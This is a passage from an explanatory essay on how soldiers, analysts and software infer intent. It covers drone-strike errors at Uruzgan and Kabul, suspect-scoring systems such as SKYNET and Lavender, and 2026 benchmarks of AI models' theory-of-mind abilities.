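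A face is usually unreadable from a drone. Lowering the brows moves them by a few millimetres. When the pupils are 10 pixels apart in the image, each pixel covers about 6 millimetres, so the movement is smaller than one pixel. Many long-range images contain even less detail. Software that sharpens the picture would fill in an expression based on the faces it was trained on, and software that labels emotions would then label that invented expression. If an analyst watching a drone feed says a man looks aggressive, the judgement almost certainly comes from his posture, his movements and what the analyst already believes about him.

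The word an observer uses to report a facial expression matters, because a commander who hears "angry driver" may not consider that the man was squinting. The label may also affect the observer's own judgement. In experiments described in *Facial Expressions and Emotion Labels Are Separate Initiators of Trait Inferences*, people who labelled a scowling face as angry rated it as more threatening and less honest than people who labelled it as disgusted. However, they chose the labels themselves, so those who already found the face threatening may have been more likely to call it angry.

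Barrett and colleagues recommend that scientists write "scowl" rather than "expression of anger" unless they have shown that scowling and anger go together. The same rule could apply to reports from soldiers and software. If a report says "The driver looked away and gripped the wheel", a second observer can check that on the video, and a commander can compare it with what frightened people normally do.

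## How soldiers and analysts infer intent from behaviour

People usually judge intent by watching what somebody does, rather than from the face alone. They think of a goal that would explain the behaviour and expect the next action to fit it. A crew that sees a man stop beside a road, look both ways and start digging may decide within seconds that he is burying a bomb. It will then expect him to lay a wire, and may take any thin dark line on the screen to be that wire.

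### Working back from an action to a goal

In 2009 the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described this reasoning as planning in reverse. Someone who knows how people pursue a goal can work back from an action to the goal behind it. In symbols,

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The left side of the formula is the probability that a person has a certain goal, given the action the observer has seen. It is higher if people with that goal often act this way, and if the goal was common to begin with. Participants in the experiments watched a figure move through a simple maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three points. Their ratings closely matched the probabilities from the formula.

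The maze was easy in one respect, because everyone knew the three possible goals. A drone crew has to think of the possibilities itself. If nobody in the crew has heard of farmers irrigating at night, a bomb may be the only explanation that occurs to them.

The chance that a man digging near a road at night is laying a bomb depends on how many other men dig there, even if the video looks the same. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 men near the road at night in each of two valleys, and in each valley 5 of them are digging to lay bombs. In the first valley, farmers water their fields by day and only 5 of the other 995 men dig, so half of the diggers are laying bombs. In the second, farmers take turns watering their fields all night and 195 of the other men dig, so only 5 of the 200 diggers, or 2.5 percent, are laying bombs.

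American troops were slow to learn how to read local behaviour. An infantry officer told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that digging at night was "suicidal" in Iraq in 2006, because his unit considered it reason enough to attack. Troops later learned that Iraqi farmers often worked at night to avoid the heat. In Afghanistan, an army lawyer stationed near a village with a single source of water said that soldiers saw people hacking at dykes at two in the morning. Experienced troops also noticed whether a man's rifle was slung over his shoulder or in his hands, and whether children were playing football in the usual place or their parents were pulling them indoors.

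Recent events also change what soldiers consider normal. Sergeant Graham Phillips told the Harvard clinic that local men with guns were common in many parts of Iraq, and that US troops did not treat them as hostile. After an uprising in the Sadr City district of Baghdad in March 2008, he said, the threshold for hostile intent "went way down". Some of that change was reasonable, since an armed man in Sadr City was more likely to be an enemy after the uprising than before it. But soldiers have no way to calculate how much more suspicious they should become, and fear also makes them more suspicious. Another army lawyer, Captain Bob Hodges, said that people who take fire every day find a broader range of behaviour suspicious.

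### What people can tell from movement

People can recognise some goals from very little information. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people who were chasing, fighting or hiding from each other.

That film had no right answer, so it could not show whether the students were accurate. In 2005 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested accuracy by asking pairs of people to chase, court, fight or otherwise interact by steering two shapes around a screen. They then showed recordings of the shapes to other people. Adults in Germany and in Shuar villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon both identified the interaction far more often than chance.

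People also see goals that do not exist. Tao Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Brian Scholl found in 2010 that arrow-shaped figures moving at random seemed to hunt a disc when they all kept pointing at it. Trucks on a single mountain road will also point the same way, regardless of their drivers' intent.

The best test with real behaviour used security-camera footage from British towns. In 2004 Tom Troscianko and colleagues showed 100 clips to 50 professional camera operators and 50 people without experience, stopped each clip before anything happened, and asked them to rate how likely trouble was. Eighteen clips came before a fight or vandalism, 18 looked similar but nothing followed, and 64 showed ordinary scenes. Both groups could tell the clips that came before a crime from the others, including the similar ones, mainly by gestures and body position.

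So people can predict violence from behaviour to some extent. But the viewers were watching their own society at close range, and nearly one clip in five ended in a crime, a far higher share than an operator would see in a normal shift. The professionals did no better than the novices. The team noted that this might be because most of the professionals were men, since a second experiment gave weak evidence that women did better.

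Armed forces try to teach soldiers to infer intent from behaviour. Since 2007 the US Marine Corps has run a course called Combat Hunter, which trains marines to learn what is normal in a place and notice departures from it. Evaluations of the course and its offshoots have relied mostly on knowledge tests, trainees' opinions and staged exercises, so they are not good evidence that graduates judge strangers' intent more accurately in war.

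Training can also teach the wrong expectations. Jacob Sells, an infantryman who served in Iraq, told the Harvard clinic that in his training, unlike in the field, anyone with a gun was usually hostile. When Phillips arrived in Iraq, he was surprised by how many armed men without uniforms were running unofficial checkpoints.

Specific advice may work better. In 2006 General Peter Chiarelli told US-led forces in Iraq to consider how many people were in an approaching vehicle, because suicide bombers usually drove alone. He also standardised warning procedures and made warning shots a last resort. According to the clinic, civilian deaths and injuries in such encounters fell from 480 in the second half of 2005 to 200 in the first half of 2006. Chiarelli made these changes together, so it is unclear how much the advice about passengers contributed.

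### Experiments on whether to shoot

In 2002 Joshua Correll and colleagues studied a much faster judgement in the laboratory. Students played a video game in which men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or wallet, and had to press one button to shoot armed men and another to spare unarmed ones. In the experiment with the tightest time limit, 630 milliseconds, the students' errors differed by the race of the man shown.

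| Man in the picture | Error | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Player shot him | about 16% | about 12% |
| Armed | Player did not shoot him | about 7% | about 12% |

Players told guns from phones about equally well whatever the man's race, but they had a lower threshold for shooting Black men. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 such studies in 2015 and found the same difference in threshold, though it was small on average.

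Racial bias in decisions to shoot does not appear in every group. Correll's team reported in 2007 that police officers made fewer mistakes than civilians and did not have a lower threshold for shooting Black men, although race still affected how fast they reacted. In 2016 Lois James and colleagues tested 80 officers with realistic, life-size videos and found the opposite bias. The officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and shot fewer unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. Officers may be unusually careful when they know researchers are watching, so neither study establishes how they behave on the street. Soldiers abroad may have other biases. In a 2008 study by Christian Unkelbach and colleagues, Australian students shot more often at figures in Muslim headgear.

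Fear also lowers the threshold for shooting. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had 36 Dutch police officers respond to videos of suspects who either fired or surrendered. In half of the trials, a small cannon could shoot plastic bullets at the officers, and in those trials they shot more of the surrendering suspects. Their eye movements did not change, so the team concluded that anxious officers looked at the same things but relied more on what they expected to see.

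Some people also find it harder than others to stop an action they have started. Adam Biggs, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff found in 2015 that volunteers who did poorly on a test of this ability shot more civilians in a simulated shooting game. Training in stopping reduced the number of civilians they shot. The volunteers were not soldiers and the weapon was a game controller, but the result suggests that in some wrongful shootings the shooter correctly recognises a civilian, but too late to stop.

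What officers had heard beforehand had the largest effect. In a 2020 experiment by Paul Taylor, 306 police officers answered a simulated call about a possible trespasser, who then pulled a phone from his pocket. Of the officers told by the dispatcher that he seemed to be holding a phone, 6 percent shot him. So did 28 percent of those told nothing about what he was holding, and 62 percent of those told it looked like a gun.

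A gun alone does not establish hostile intent, so these experiments cover only part of the judgement a soldier makes. They also don't show whether people would do better with more time. Intelligence analysts usually have more time, but they can become more confident in a mistaken judgement as they work. In 1989, Martin Tolcott and colleagues gave US Army analysts a battlefield scenario and asked where the enemy would attack. As new reports came in, the analysts tended to become more confident in their first answer, whichever it was, and gave more weight to reports that supported it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.

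### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. American special forces were operating in the nearby village of Khod, and their commander believed the vehicles carried insurgents coming to attack. The passengers were more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, but later accounts put the number of dead at about 16.

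Observers had been following the convoy for more than four hours. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of what the observers said to one another. A Predator drone crew in Nevada controlled the main camera, video screeners in Florida examined its pictures, and the crew radioed the screeners' findings to the special forces.

| What observers saw or heard | What they inferred | What was happening |
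|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles together before dawn | An insurgent convoy | Villagers were making a long journey |
| Men kneeling to pray | Taliban | Muslims were saying the dawn prayer |
| Mostly adult men | "Military-aged males", so possible fighters | Labourers, students and shopkeepers were travelling for work or study |
| Long shapes in blurred video | Rifles | The pictures were too poor to tell |
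| Insurgents talking on phones in the area | Confirmation that the convoy was hostile | The callers were somewhere else |
| A turn away from the soldiers | An attempt to attack from the side | The convoy was continuing its journey |

The prayer shows most clearly how knowledge of local custom can mislead. According to Mother Jones' *What To Read This Morning* (2011), which quotes the Los Angeles Times' account of the transcript, the camera operator watched the men kneel and said, "This is definitely it, this is their force." He added that praying is what they do. The Taliban do pray at dawn, but so do most Afghan men, so the crew could hardly use prayer to tell them apart. In terms of the formula, praying was about equally likely under both goals and should not have changed the crew's estimate.

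There was better evidence that the group included civilians. The screeners reported children, and The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* recounts that a crew member said he really doubted it. The pilot then told the soldiers about "a possible rifle and two possible children near the SUV". As the morning went on, the talk changed from "children" to "adolescents", who might be fighters. The crew demanded clearer evidence of children than of rifles, although they were looking for both in the same blurred pictures.

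The military investigation blamed the crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also found that headquarters in Afghanistan had failed to analyse the evidence and pass it on. The commander on the ground therefore did not know who was in the vehicles or even which way they were heading. Six officers received reprimands or admonishments.

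At 5:31 am the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned that he had fuel for only about five more minutes unless he received orders to fire, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The ground commander let the gunship go and waited for hours, and U.S. Forces-Afghanistan credited him with "tactical patience". But the observers spent those hours looking for weapons and fighters, so they gathered more material that seemed to support the first guess.

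Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, offers another explanation. He argues that the Americans had already decided that they wanted to strike and were working to make the strike lawful. To do that, they needed to find weapons, men of military age and a movement they could call tactical. Holder says they kept asking whether they had met these conditions and never asked who else the passengers might be, but he doesn't accuse them of knowing that the passengers were civilians. He notes that the investigators treated most of this as normal practice, though he concedes that a single case cannot show how common it is.

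Both explanations fit the treatment of the children, but they suggest different remedies. If the cause was confirmation bias, a colleague assigned to argue the other side might have helped. If Holder is right, that colleague would also need to challenge the checklist, because nearly any group of Afghan travellers would include men of military age, and any vehicle that changes direction can look as if it is manoeuvring.

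After opening fire, the helicopter crews noticed brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present, and stopped firing, the Southeast Missourian reported. They had a closer view than the Predator crew and had not spent the morning building a case against the convoy.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children, and the youngest was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

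Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. A US team in Qatar was trying to prevent another attack and had intelligence that the attackers might use a white Corolla. The team followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours. The New York Times later reconstructed his day from security-camera footage and interviews with his colleagues.

| What the team saw | What it inferred | What Ahmadi was doing |
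|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla near a suspected Islamic State house | The car in the intelligence reports | Driving to work in a very common model |
| A computer bag | A possible bomb | Collecting a laptop |
| Several stops and changes of passengers | Meetings with accomplices | Running errands and giving colleagues lifts |
| Men carefully loading containers | Explosives | Taking water home |
| The car entering a courtyard near the airport | Preparation for an attack | Coming home from work |

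None of these sights was much more likely from a bomber than from an ordinary driver, though together they seemed to point to a bomber. Suppose each of the last four, and the car's presence near the house, was one and a half times as likely from a bomber. If the five were independent, they would multiply the odds that the car was the bomber's by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A starting chance of one in a thousand would rise to less than 1 percent, and a starting chance of one in ten to about 46 percent. The conclusion therefore depended almost entirely on whether the original intelligence referred to this particular Corolla, which eight hours of video could do little to check.

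Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people in his investigation of the strike and found no violation of the law of war. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike "combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

The strongest contrary evidence was video showing a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch. Said thought analysts could easily have missed the child in real time, according to The Washington Times (2021). CNN reported that the CIA had also warned of civilians at the site, but only seconds before the missile hit. More ordinary evidence, such as Ahmadi's stop at an aid organisation's office, did not change the team's view because the team did not know what the building was and interpreted the stop to fit what it already believed.

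Said defended the team in part, saying in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks." The team had hours. Its members also had good reason to fear another bombing, and if they had been right about the car, waiting could have led to many deaths at the airport. The Intercept (2021) was harsher, concluding that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin". Outsiders cannot easily tell which view is right because the Pentagon classified Said's report and released only a one-page summary, as Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* (2021) points out.

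Officers continued to believe the mistaken account after the strike. They took a second blast in the courtyard as proof that the car had held explosives, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the attack "righteous" a few days later. Central Command eventually concluded that the blast had probably come from a gas tank. Said recommended that strike teams include somebody whose job is to question the team's assumptions. That could help if the person has the authority to delay a strike and access to the original intelligence, because the team's summary would repeat any mistakes the team had made.

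### Asking, waiting and knowing the place

*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a US Joint Staff paper by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, recommends several ways to get better information before firing. These include long-range sights, which can show whether someone is carrying a long-handled tool or a weapon, warning devices, and patience where the situation allows it. The paper's analysis of Afghanistan found that efforts to reduce civilian casualties did not appear to increase friendly casualties or reduce effectiveness. That finding is an average, however, and waiting could still put troops at risk in a particular case.

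Local soldiers may recognise behaviour that puzzles foreigners. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) found that troops had attributed hostile intent to civilians who had only acted unexpectedly. It also found lower rates of civilian casualties when foreign troops worked with Afghan forces, and troops said their partners helped them read cultural cues. However, commanders may have brought Afghan units on less dangerous operations, which would also lower the rate. The study also criticised the Afghan army's fire discipline.

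Local knowledge does not always settle what happened. After one night airstrike, an Afghan police chief said the five dead men were farmers loading cucumbers into a taxi, while an American spokeswoman said they were militants putting explosives in a van, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Afghan police claim US airstrike killed five farmers*. In Pajhwok Afghan News' *4 civilians dead in Kapisa airstrike, official claims*, one local official said the victims of another strike were farmers irrigating their land at night, while another local official said they were Taliban with guns and grenades.

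Asking the person directly is often the best option, but he has to be able to understand the question and have time to answer it. The van driver at Barisha had almost no time to respond to the warning shots. The Americans had hours in Uruzgan and Kabul, but they never put a question to the people they were watching. A roadblock might have shown who was in the Uruzgan convoy. In Kabul, a discreet call to the aid organisation might have explained the Corolla, if the team had known whose office it was.

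How well a person judges intent therefore depends heavily on where he is and what he can do. A sergeant who has patrolled a valley for six months may recognise the man digging by the road. If he doesn't, he can send an Afghan colleague to talk to the man, or wait to see whether water runs down the ditch. A crew on the other side of the world, with a blurred picture and a warning about bombers, has few of these advantages. The shooting experiments give little reason to expect people to be accurate when they are frightened, hurried or already convinced of the answer.

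## How machines infer intent from behaviour

Developers have three main ways to make software infer what people are doing and why. Activity recognition names the action in a video, such as digging. Inverse planning works back from actions to a likely goal. Suspect scoring rates people by how closely their phone use, contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters. An army could also ask a general-purpose AI model what the people in a video intend, and researchers have begun to test how well such models do this.

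### Labelling actions in video

An activity recogniser is trained much like an object detector, but on short video clips labelled with actions such as "carrying" or "digging", so it learns which changes from frame to frame go with each action. Some systems first estimate the positions of a person's joints, then classify the movements of the resulting stick figure. This removes distracting backgrounds, but the camera has to show elbows and knees. From high above, a man digging may be only a patch of a few pixels that lengthens and shortens.

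Networks also learn to use the setting as a shortcut for identifying actions. Most clips of swimming contain water, so a network can label them correctly by recognising the water. In 2019 Philippe Weinzaepfel and Grégory Rogez collected clips of people miming actions without the usual objects or surroundings, and networks trained on ordinary video often failed to identify the action. A network trained on videos of bomb-laying might learn to flag any man beside a road at night, whatever he is doing.

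A correct label for an action does not establish the motive behind it. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *MultivationBench*, give the example of a woman at a formal dinner whose action is correctly labelled "reaching for a phone". At first she seems curious or bored. Two pictures later the screen shows a family photograph, and because she has been sitting alone, it now seems more likely that she misses her family.

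### Inverse planning

Inverse planning applies to software the formula that described how people judge goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The program finds the first term on the right by calculating, for each goal, how much every available action would advance it and what the action's drawbacks would be. It then assumes people usually choose good actions. A common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's value for that goal and β is how reliably people pick the best option. If β is zero, people act at random and their actions give no evidence of their goals. If β is high, a single detour is strong evidence against a goal. The second term, the prior probability of each goal, has to come from knowledge of the place.

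Suppose a program considers only two goals, laying a bomb and clearing an irrigation ditch, and a man with either goal has a 0.2 probability of digging at a certain spot. In one village, farmers water their fields at night and nobody has found a bomb for a year, so the developers set the prior probability that he is laying a bomb at 0.02. In another village, the farmers have fled and three bombs have exploded this month, so the developers set it at 0.80.

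| | Farmed village | Abandoned village |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb: P(digging given goal) × prior | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 |
| Ditch: P(digging given goal) × prior | 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Probability of a bomb, given digging | 0.004 / 0.200 = 2% | 0.16 / 0.20 = 80% |

Both explanations predict the digging equally well, so observing it does not change the program's estimate of which one is true. Two analysts who disagree about this man's intent do so because they hold different beliefs about the village, and a sharper video of the digging would not settle their disagreement.

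A different action could help distinguish a farmer from a bomb-layer. If the man walks 50 metres along the ditch and digs again, and a farmer is ten times as likely as a bomb-layer to do that, the probability of a bomb falls to 0.2 percent in the farmed village and 29 percent in the abandoned one.

The program also divides all the probability among the goals on its list. If the man in the abandoned village is digging up scrap metal to sell, and the developers did not think of that, the program will still report an 80 percent chance of a bomb after he first digs.

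Later versions infer a person's beliefs as well as his goals. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, explain that this accounts for actions that make sense only to someone who is mistaken, such as searching an empty cupboard. Some recent systems use a language model to estimate how likely an action would be under each goal, so developers no longer need to build a planner for every setting. These estimates depend on the model's training text, which may include little about this valley.

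### Scoring people from their records

Intelligence agencies often have more data about a person's phone than about his physical actions. They can use call records, contacts and locations to build a pattern of life, a record of his routine, and compare it with the routines of known fighters. A program calculates features for each person, such as how many known fighters he calls and how often he changes phones. It learns which combinations of features distinguish known fighters from everyone else, then gives each person a score. The agency investigates or targets people who score above a threshold.

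The "everybody else" group includes members whom the agency has not yet found. When someone in this group gets a high score, the developers can't tell from the data whether the program has wrongly flagged a non-member or found an unknown member.

The US National Security Agency used a program called SKYNET to search for al-Qaeda couriers in the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan, according to slides that The Intercept published in 2015. Its developers had seven known couriers as examples. The program gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included travelling to interview militants. The data on his movements may have been entirely accurate, but reporters and couriers make some of the same journeys, so the program could not tell them apart by their journeys alone.

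### Lavender

The best-known suspect-scoring system is Lavender. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, described it based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when marked men entered their family homes, where the army often bombed them at night.

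According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The training data included some civil defence workers, whose job is to rescue people and fight fires. A program trained on them as examples of militants would give people higher scores for having a rescue worker's habits.

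The full list of Lavender's inputs is not public. Common Dreams quotes examples of possible inputs from a book by a commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit: belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. Nobody has confirmed that Lavender uses these features. They would be poor evidence that someone is a militant during a bombardment, when civilians flee their homes and borrow each other's phones. According to Abraham's sources, the system wrongly marked relatives of militants, men with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant once owned. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

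One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was a man. At that speed, a single officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would reveal if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

The IDF, Israel's military, disputes most of this in a written reply to The Guardian.

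| | Abraham's sources | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that marks suspected militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Status of its output | Officers treated it "as if it were a human decision" | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Checking | Often about 20 seconds | Analysts must verify each target independently |
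| Civilian deaths | A set number allowed for each junior militant, at times 15 or 20 | An individual assessment for every target |

Part of the conflict may arise because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate.

The Israeli military says it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in April 2024 The Guardian reported on a recorded 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find new Hamas members. His method was to start from known members, calculate features of the people around them, rank the results and set a threshold. The two accounts conflict over whether the software makes predictions, although he may have been describing another tool, or one whose output analysts then checked.

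*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, judges that the military has used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

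### "90 percent accurate"

The army approved extensive use of Lavender after its intelligence unit checked a random sample and found the system 90 percent accurate, according to Ynetnews. Abraham puts the sample at several hundred people. With 300 people, the sampling error would be only about three percentage points either way, so sample size is not the main weakness.

The 90 percent seems to be precision, the share of marked people whom the checkers agreed were militants. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. If that precision held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million residents, so that would be about one civilian in 600. That false alarm rate would be low for a medical screening test, but here each false alarm could lead to the bombing of a family home.

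The larger problem is that classifying someone as a "militant" is itself an inference. The officers who checked Lavender's sample presumably compared it with intelligence files, which other analysts had compiled from evidence such as informants' reports and intercepted calls. If so, the 90 percent figure measures how often the software agreed with the files.

Suppose the checkers reviewed 1,000 people marked by the software and accepted 900 as militants, for a measured precision of 90 percent. If they were wrong about 15 percent of those they accepted and 10 percent of those they rejected, then 765 + 10 = 775 of the 1,000 were militants, and the true precision was 77.5 percent. The measured precision could also be too low, if the checkers rejected many real militants because they had no file on them. Mistakes shared by the software and the file are the hardest to find. If both relied on a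 record that assigned a phone to the wrong man, he would be listed as a militant in both, and the test would count him as a success.

The accuracy figure also depends on who counts as a militant. Hamas governed Gaza and had police officers and civil servants as well as fighters. Abraham's sources said that when the army used a broader definition, the program started to mark police and civil defence workers, which changed the total number of people marked. An accuracy figure measured under one definition and threshold does not apply under another.

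Lavender's label also does not describe a man's immediate intentions. In its reply, the military relies on the rule that an army may attack members of an organised armed group for their membership alone. Under that rule, the army does not need to see a man do anything hostile before attacking him, which removes a check that might have shown that the system had marked him by mistake.

### Later reporting on Lavender

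In September 2026 Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), compared with six in the first report. The larger number makes it harder to dismiss the original account as the complaints of a few officers, but testimony cannot establish an error rate, however many people give it. Overton (2026), in *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza*, separates the film's new testimony from what was already known.

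The argument has also moved from the machine's mistakes to the policy behind it. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, call the killing of civilians "a calculated and intentional act". In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. By contrast, an interview in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* describes how the Israeli military uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage. An army could use one tool to estimate how many civilians are in a building and another to decide that a man inside is a militant, so evidence that the first works well would not answer criticism of the second.

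Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that accuracy is not the same as restraint. If software halves the civilian deaths per strike but an army carries out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 50%. He recounts that two days into the war, the army had hit 1,500 targets and did not have a list of the 5,000 that Prime Minister Netanyahu asked for. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

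Ben Daniel concludes that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but the same anecdote gives a reason to doubt it. Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets," and told the army to bring down buildings, which it could have done without a target list. Ben Daniel also claims that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions, which could be true even if the bombing would have happened without AI.

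A leaked Israeli database gives a rough idea of the results. The Guardian and Abraham's magazine, +972, reported in August 2025 that the database named 47,653 people as members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures, and some of the other dead may have been fighters the military had not named. But even if every name in the database was right, most of the people killed were not in it, and a more accurate Lavender could not have saved the wives and children of men it had marked correctly.

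### AI models and other people's minds

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, want and feel "theory of mind". Several tests published in 2026 measure how well general-purpose AI models do this from stories, pictures and video, and compare the models' results with people's.

In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 591 short illustrated stories based on a psychological test for children. A model gets credit for a story only by answering every question about it correctly. In some stories the text contains all the necessary facts, while in others the reader has to look at the pictures.

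*AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 1,922 questions about what people in 258 videos, from sites such as YouTube and TikTok, feel, intend or believe about each other. In one video, a wife sees a forged medical report and concludes that her husband is infertile. He knows she believes this, so to answer a question about how he thinks she feels, a model has to track both her belief and his knowledge of it.

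MultivationBench, the source of the dinner example, presents a story picture by picture and tests whether a model can identify a character's motives. Several motives can be correct, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others.

| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| CoMMET, all the facts in the text | 76% | 93% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| CoMMET, pictures needed | 52% | 62.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
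| CoMMET, pictures needed, intention only | 40% | 29% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| AffToM, all multiple-choice questions | 89% | 64% (GPT-5.5) |
| AffToM, hidden intentions | 95% | 72% (GPT-5.5) |
| AffToM, what one person thinks another feels | 85% | 52% (GPT-5.5) |
| MultivationBench, broad motives in context | 79% | 53% (Phi-4-multimodal) |
| MultivationBench, specific motives in context | 64% | 31% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

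The best model clearly beat ordinary people on written stories, and it also did better overall when it needed the pictures. Chen and colleagues attribute people's errors to overthinking and missed details. People did far better than models on video.

People also did better than models on the intention questions in the picture stories, but they answered only a subset of the CoMMET questions, so that gap is uncertain. In one story, a girl asks her father for the big cookie, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the biggest cookie. When told that he had packed the medium one, the models made up reasons, such as that the big one was too large for a snack. A model that makes this mistake might also infer that a driver has seen a warning sign because the sign is visible in the drone's picture.

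In AffToM, models made a similar error about timing. They did worse on questions about the moment before a character learned something, and often used facts that the video revealed only later. Subtitles raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 64 to 68 percent, so part of its difficulty came from missing dialogue, which a drone does not record.

The models tested on MultivationBench were mostly small or fast ones, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast chose a motive that was not in the answer key nearly three times as often as they missed one that was. The format, which allows several answers, may explain part of this difference, but in targeting, inferring a motive that isn't there is the more dangerous mistake. Chung and colleagues advise against using their benchmark to infer real people's motives in surveillance or policing.

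Test writers or annotators decided what each character wanted or felt, so a high score on any of these tests shows agreement with other observers, as with the ratings of facial expressions. AI companies have since released stronger models, and some of these gaps have probably narrowed.

### How much survives when the tests change

Earlier models often failed when researchers slightly changed a familiar puzzle. In the classic version, a bag of popcorn is labelled chocolate, and the model has to predict what someone who reads the label will believe is inside. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, but the model he tested still answered that the person would expect chocolate. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models' grasp of other minds remains fragile in unfamiliar or adversarial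 conditions. Most of the results it cites on this question come from models of the GPT-4 generation or older, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

Much of the difficulty in inferring intent is keeping track of where things are and who has seen or heard what. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model turns a story into a list of actions, and an ordinary program uses the list to track these facts. The language model then answers the question from the program's record. On MMToM-QA, a test about people looking for things around a house, the tool raised GPT-4o's score from 61 to 88 percent, above the human score of 82.5 percent. On the test's questions about goals alone, the score rose from 43.5 to 86 percent. With the tool, GPT-4o came close to the human score on a test with several characters, at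 89 percent against 93.5, but was further behind on a test about conversations, at 80 percent against 87.5.

Liao and colleagues measured the effect of altering stories more directly, by moving an object in 50 scenarios while a character was out of the room. Without a separate record of what each character knew, their system always identified the object's location correctly, but it identified the character's belief correctly only 22 percent of the time. With such records, that figure rose to 99 percent. Their full system scored 95 percent on MMToM-QA, also using GPT-4o.

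So nearly all of the ability survived that change with the separate records, but very little did without them. This is encouraging, because computers keep records well, and both teams used a model from 2024. However, the tool built by Yi's team handles only seven actions, such as opening, grabbing and telling, and the stories include every event that matters. In 27 of the 40 errors the team examined, the record was correct. In one of these, a woman saw some chips in a microwave and left them there, and the model concluded that she had been looking for chips. Inverse planning would have favoured the opposite conclusion, since someone who wants chips usually takes them.

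### From these tests to war
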